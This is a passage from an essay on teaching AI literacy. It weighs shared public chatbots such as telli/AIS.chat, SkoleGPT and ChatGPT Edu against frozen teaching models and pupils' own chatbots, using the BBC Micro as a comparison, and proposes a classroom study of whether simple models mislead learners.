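Germany already has the largest part of such a service. All sixteen states commissioned telli, a chatbot for schools, from FWU, their joint institute for educational media. heise online's *Telli* reports that Lower Saxony tested it with 30 schools before opening it to every public school in the state, after a procurement error had delayed the project. The Digital Pact for Schools, a federal and state fund for digital schooling, paid for the development. The software is open source, but it passes questions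 to several companies' models, including OpenAI's, according to heise online's *Chatbot for schools*. In December 2025 FWU (2025) announced that telli now offered the GPT-5 models. Telli gives schools privacy and equal access, but teachers can't count on last year's worksheet still working, because the models change.

The states had to rename telli to AIS.chat. Nicole Bäumler, a Social Democrat in Bavaria's state parliament, asked there what the change would cost and how the government would keep the extra work from taking up lesson time.

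Other services come closer to a fixed model. Christensen's *Teaching with Transparent AI* presents SkoleGPT, an open-source chatbot for Danish schools, as a way for teachers to regain some say over AI. Since April 2026, the universities of North Rhine-Westphalia have shared a set of open-weight models, including Mistral Small 4 and OpenAI's GPT OSS. TU Dortmund's *„Inferenz NRW“ ist gestartet* (2026) explains that the state ministry pays, so universities can use the models at no further charge for now. The operator could keep one of these models unchanged for ten years. By contrast, the ChatGPT Edu service that Estonia buys for its schools includes OpenAI's latest models.

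The German services are free to users, but the ministries have to limit their use. Telli has a usage cap that users cannot raise, according to the University of Münster's *Digitale Tools für innerhalb und außerhalb der Schule*, while SchulKI, a commercial rival for schools, charges €7.99 or €9.99 a month depending on the cap. For a frozen public chatbot running a small model, computing may be a small part of the cost. If a million people each asked 20 questions a week for ten weeks, and each question and answer together came to a thousand pieces of text, the model would process 200 billion pieces. At 20p per million, the bill would be £40,000. That price is an assumption, but even ten times as much would be modest for a national campaign. Staff to answer questions, test the model, protect children and deal with complaints would cost far more.

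An operator may have good reasons to change a chatbot, however. If somebody finds a way to make it give dangerous advice, it would be irresponsible to leave the fault in place so that existing worksheets still work. The operator could publish dated editions, much as Acorn released revised versions of BBC BASIC, and keep the old ones available to classes unless they were dangerous. It could also publish the chatbot's standing instructions and a list of changes, which would give learners better documentation than commercial chatbots usually have.

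The bigger difficulty is that people might not use a chatbot frozen at one version. The technology lead at a Tallinn high school told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that most pupils wanted the programs they already had, and that ChatGPT Edu was worse than the ordinary version at some things, such as pictures. A frozen chatbot would fall further behind every month. That matters less for ten lessons than for daily use, but BBC Micro owners were eager to use their machines at home.

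A BBC chatbot would also give wrong answers under the BBC's name. The corporation has criticised commercial chatbots for distorting its news, so it would need to make clear that its own was meant for study and could not be relied on for facts. The warning would be easier to remember because a frozen model has no information about events after its training.

### Habits without a common tool

Most AI teaching already takes place without a shared machine. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI evolves with flexible resources for every classroom* describes single introductory lessons for pupils aged 8 to 12 and 13 to 16, some developed with Google DeepMind. They are meant for teachers who are not computing specialists and have little room in the timetable. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists a lesson in which pupils research a topic using chatbots and other kinds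 of source, and compare the sources' strengths. Another, "Machines that believe", covers wrong and biased answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

This option costs least and suits adults best, because they can practise on whatever their employer has bought. It also avoids Sinclair's complaint about tying learners to one machine. Skills such as checking a total against a bank statement or blocking an agent from making payments will still be useful when the product changes.

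The weakness of having learners use their own chatbots is that the teacher can't rehearse what they will see. If thirty people ask their chatbots to summarise the same article, some summaries may contain an error and others none. A good teacher can turn this into a lesson by having the class sort the summaries and check each statement against the article. But no answer key can show learners what should appear on their own screens, and a beginner alone at home after a television programme has nobody to ask whether the problem is the prompt, the settings or the product. In 1982 the BBC wanted a single dialect of BASIC to spare beginners this kind of confusion.

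Fenton writes of digital skills that there is "no 'one size fits all'", and several devices can work alongside each other. The options here are also easy to combine. A class could spend two lessons with a fixed model, where everyone can see the same mistake, and then look for the same kind of mistake in their own chatbots.

### Would a simple model mislead people?

The objection to all the teaching models is that people would learn about something they never use. Someone who has studied a small frozen model may conclude that AI is stupid, that it gives the same answer every time and that its mistakes are easy to spot. All three conclusions would mislead them about commercial systems, and the last two could be dangerous.

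Some evidence supports the first worry. The Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses rejected more of its correct answers, and a small model that fails at school mathematics could leave the same impression more vividly. Repeatability can also mislead pupils, because the same wrong date on thirty screens looks like confirmation even though all thirty machines have run the same calculation.

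The micro:bit can mislead children more subtly about how language models learn. The Micro:bit Educational Foundation's *micro:bit CreateAI* page teaches that AI systems are "only as good as the data collected and labelled by humans". That is nearly true of a model that recognises waving, but a language model learns mostly from text that nobody has labelled. A child who takes the slogan literally may imagine that staff at OpenAI mark each sentence true or false, and so trust the chatbot too much. The child may also expect to fix a chatbot by adding examples, as the class did with the second pupil's waves, but users cannot retrain a commercial model in that way.

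First lessons always simplify, and the BBC Micro was very different from the computers that ran airlines and banks. Radcliffe's team used the programmes to connect the two. The comparison worked because both machines followed stored instructions in order, so a rule learnt on the small one held on the large one. A small language model is a good teaching model for the same reason. Like the largest chatbots, it produces text one piece at a time from probabilities, and it differs from them mainly in size, training and the tools attached to it. The micro:bit suits some lessons, such as the effect of missing data, but not others. Neither is much use for teaching about agents, because neither sends emails or deletes files. For that, Meera would need a practice agent with a folder of copied invoices.

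*Scribo, ergo sum 2* (2026), a Danish teaching guide from tekforstaa.dk, has a class build its own language model to understand how ChatGPT or Copilot works. The idea can be tried on paper. Suppose thirty pupils each write a sentence about yesterday that begins with "I", and twelve of them continue with "went", nine with "ate" and nine with other words. The class's model will continue "I" with "went" 40 per cent of the time. It will sometimes produce "I went" for a pupil who stayed in bed all day, because it contains only word counts and no information about that pupil. Nobody will mistake a tally on a whiteboard for ChatGPT, so the exercise can teach this point without suggesting that a real chatbot is equally crude.

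The more realistic the teaching model, the more a teacher has to explain how it differs from a commercial chatbot. The best way to do this is to show the class. After getting the same answer from the fixed model thirty times, pupils can write down what they expect to change, then give the same prompt to a current commercial chatbot. Some will correctly predict a better answer. Others will look for the small model's obvious blunder, not find it, and have to check the facts another way. Pupils need that last experience, and they wouldn't get it from the small model alone.

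Researchers could test the objection by teaching some classes with a fixed model, some with a commercial chatbot and some with both. A month later, they could give every class the commercial chatbot and count the errors pupils accept and the good answers they reject. If the pupils taught only with the fixed model rejected more good answers, the critics would be right about that lesson. If the pupils who had used both did best, schools could teach with both, and pupils would only need to open one more browser tab.
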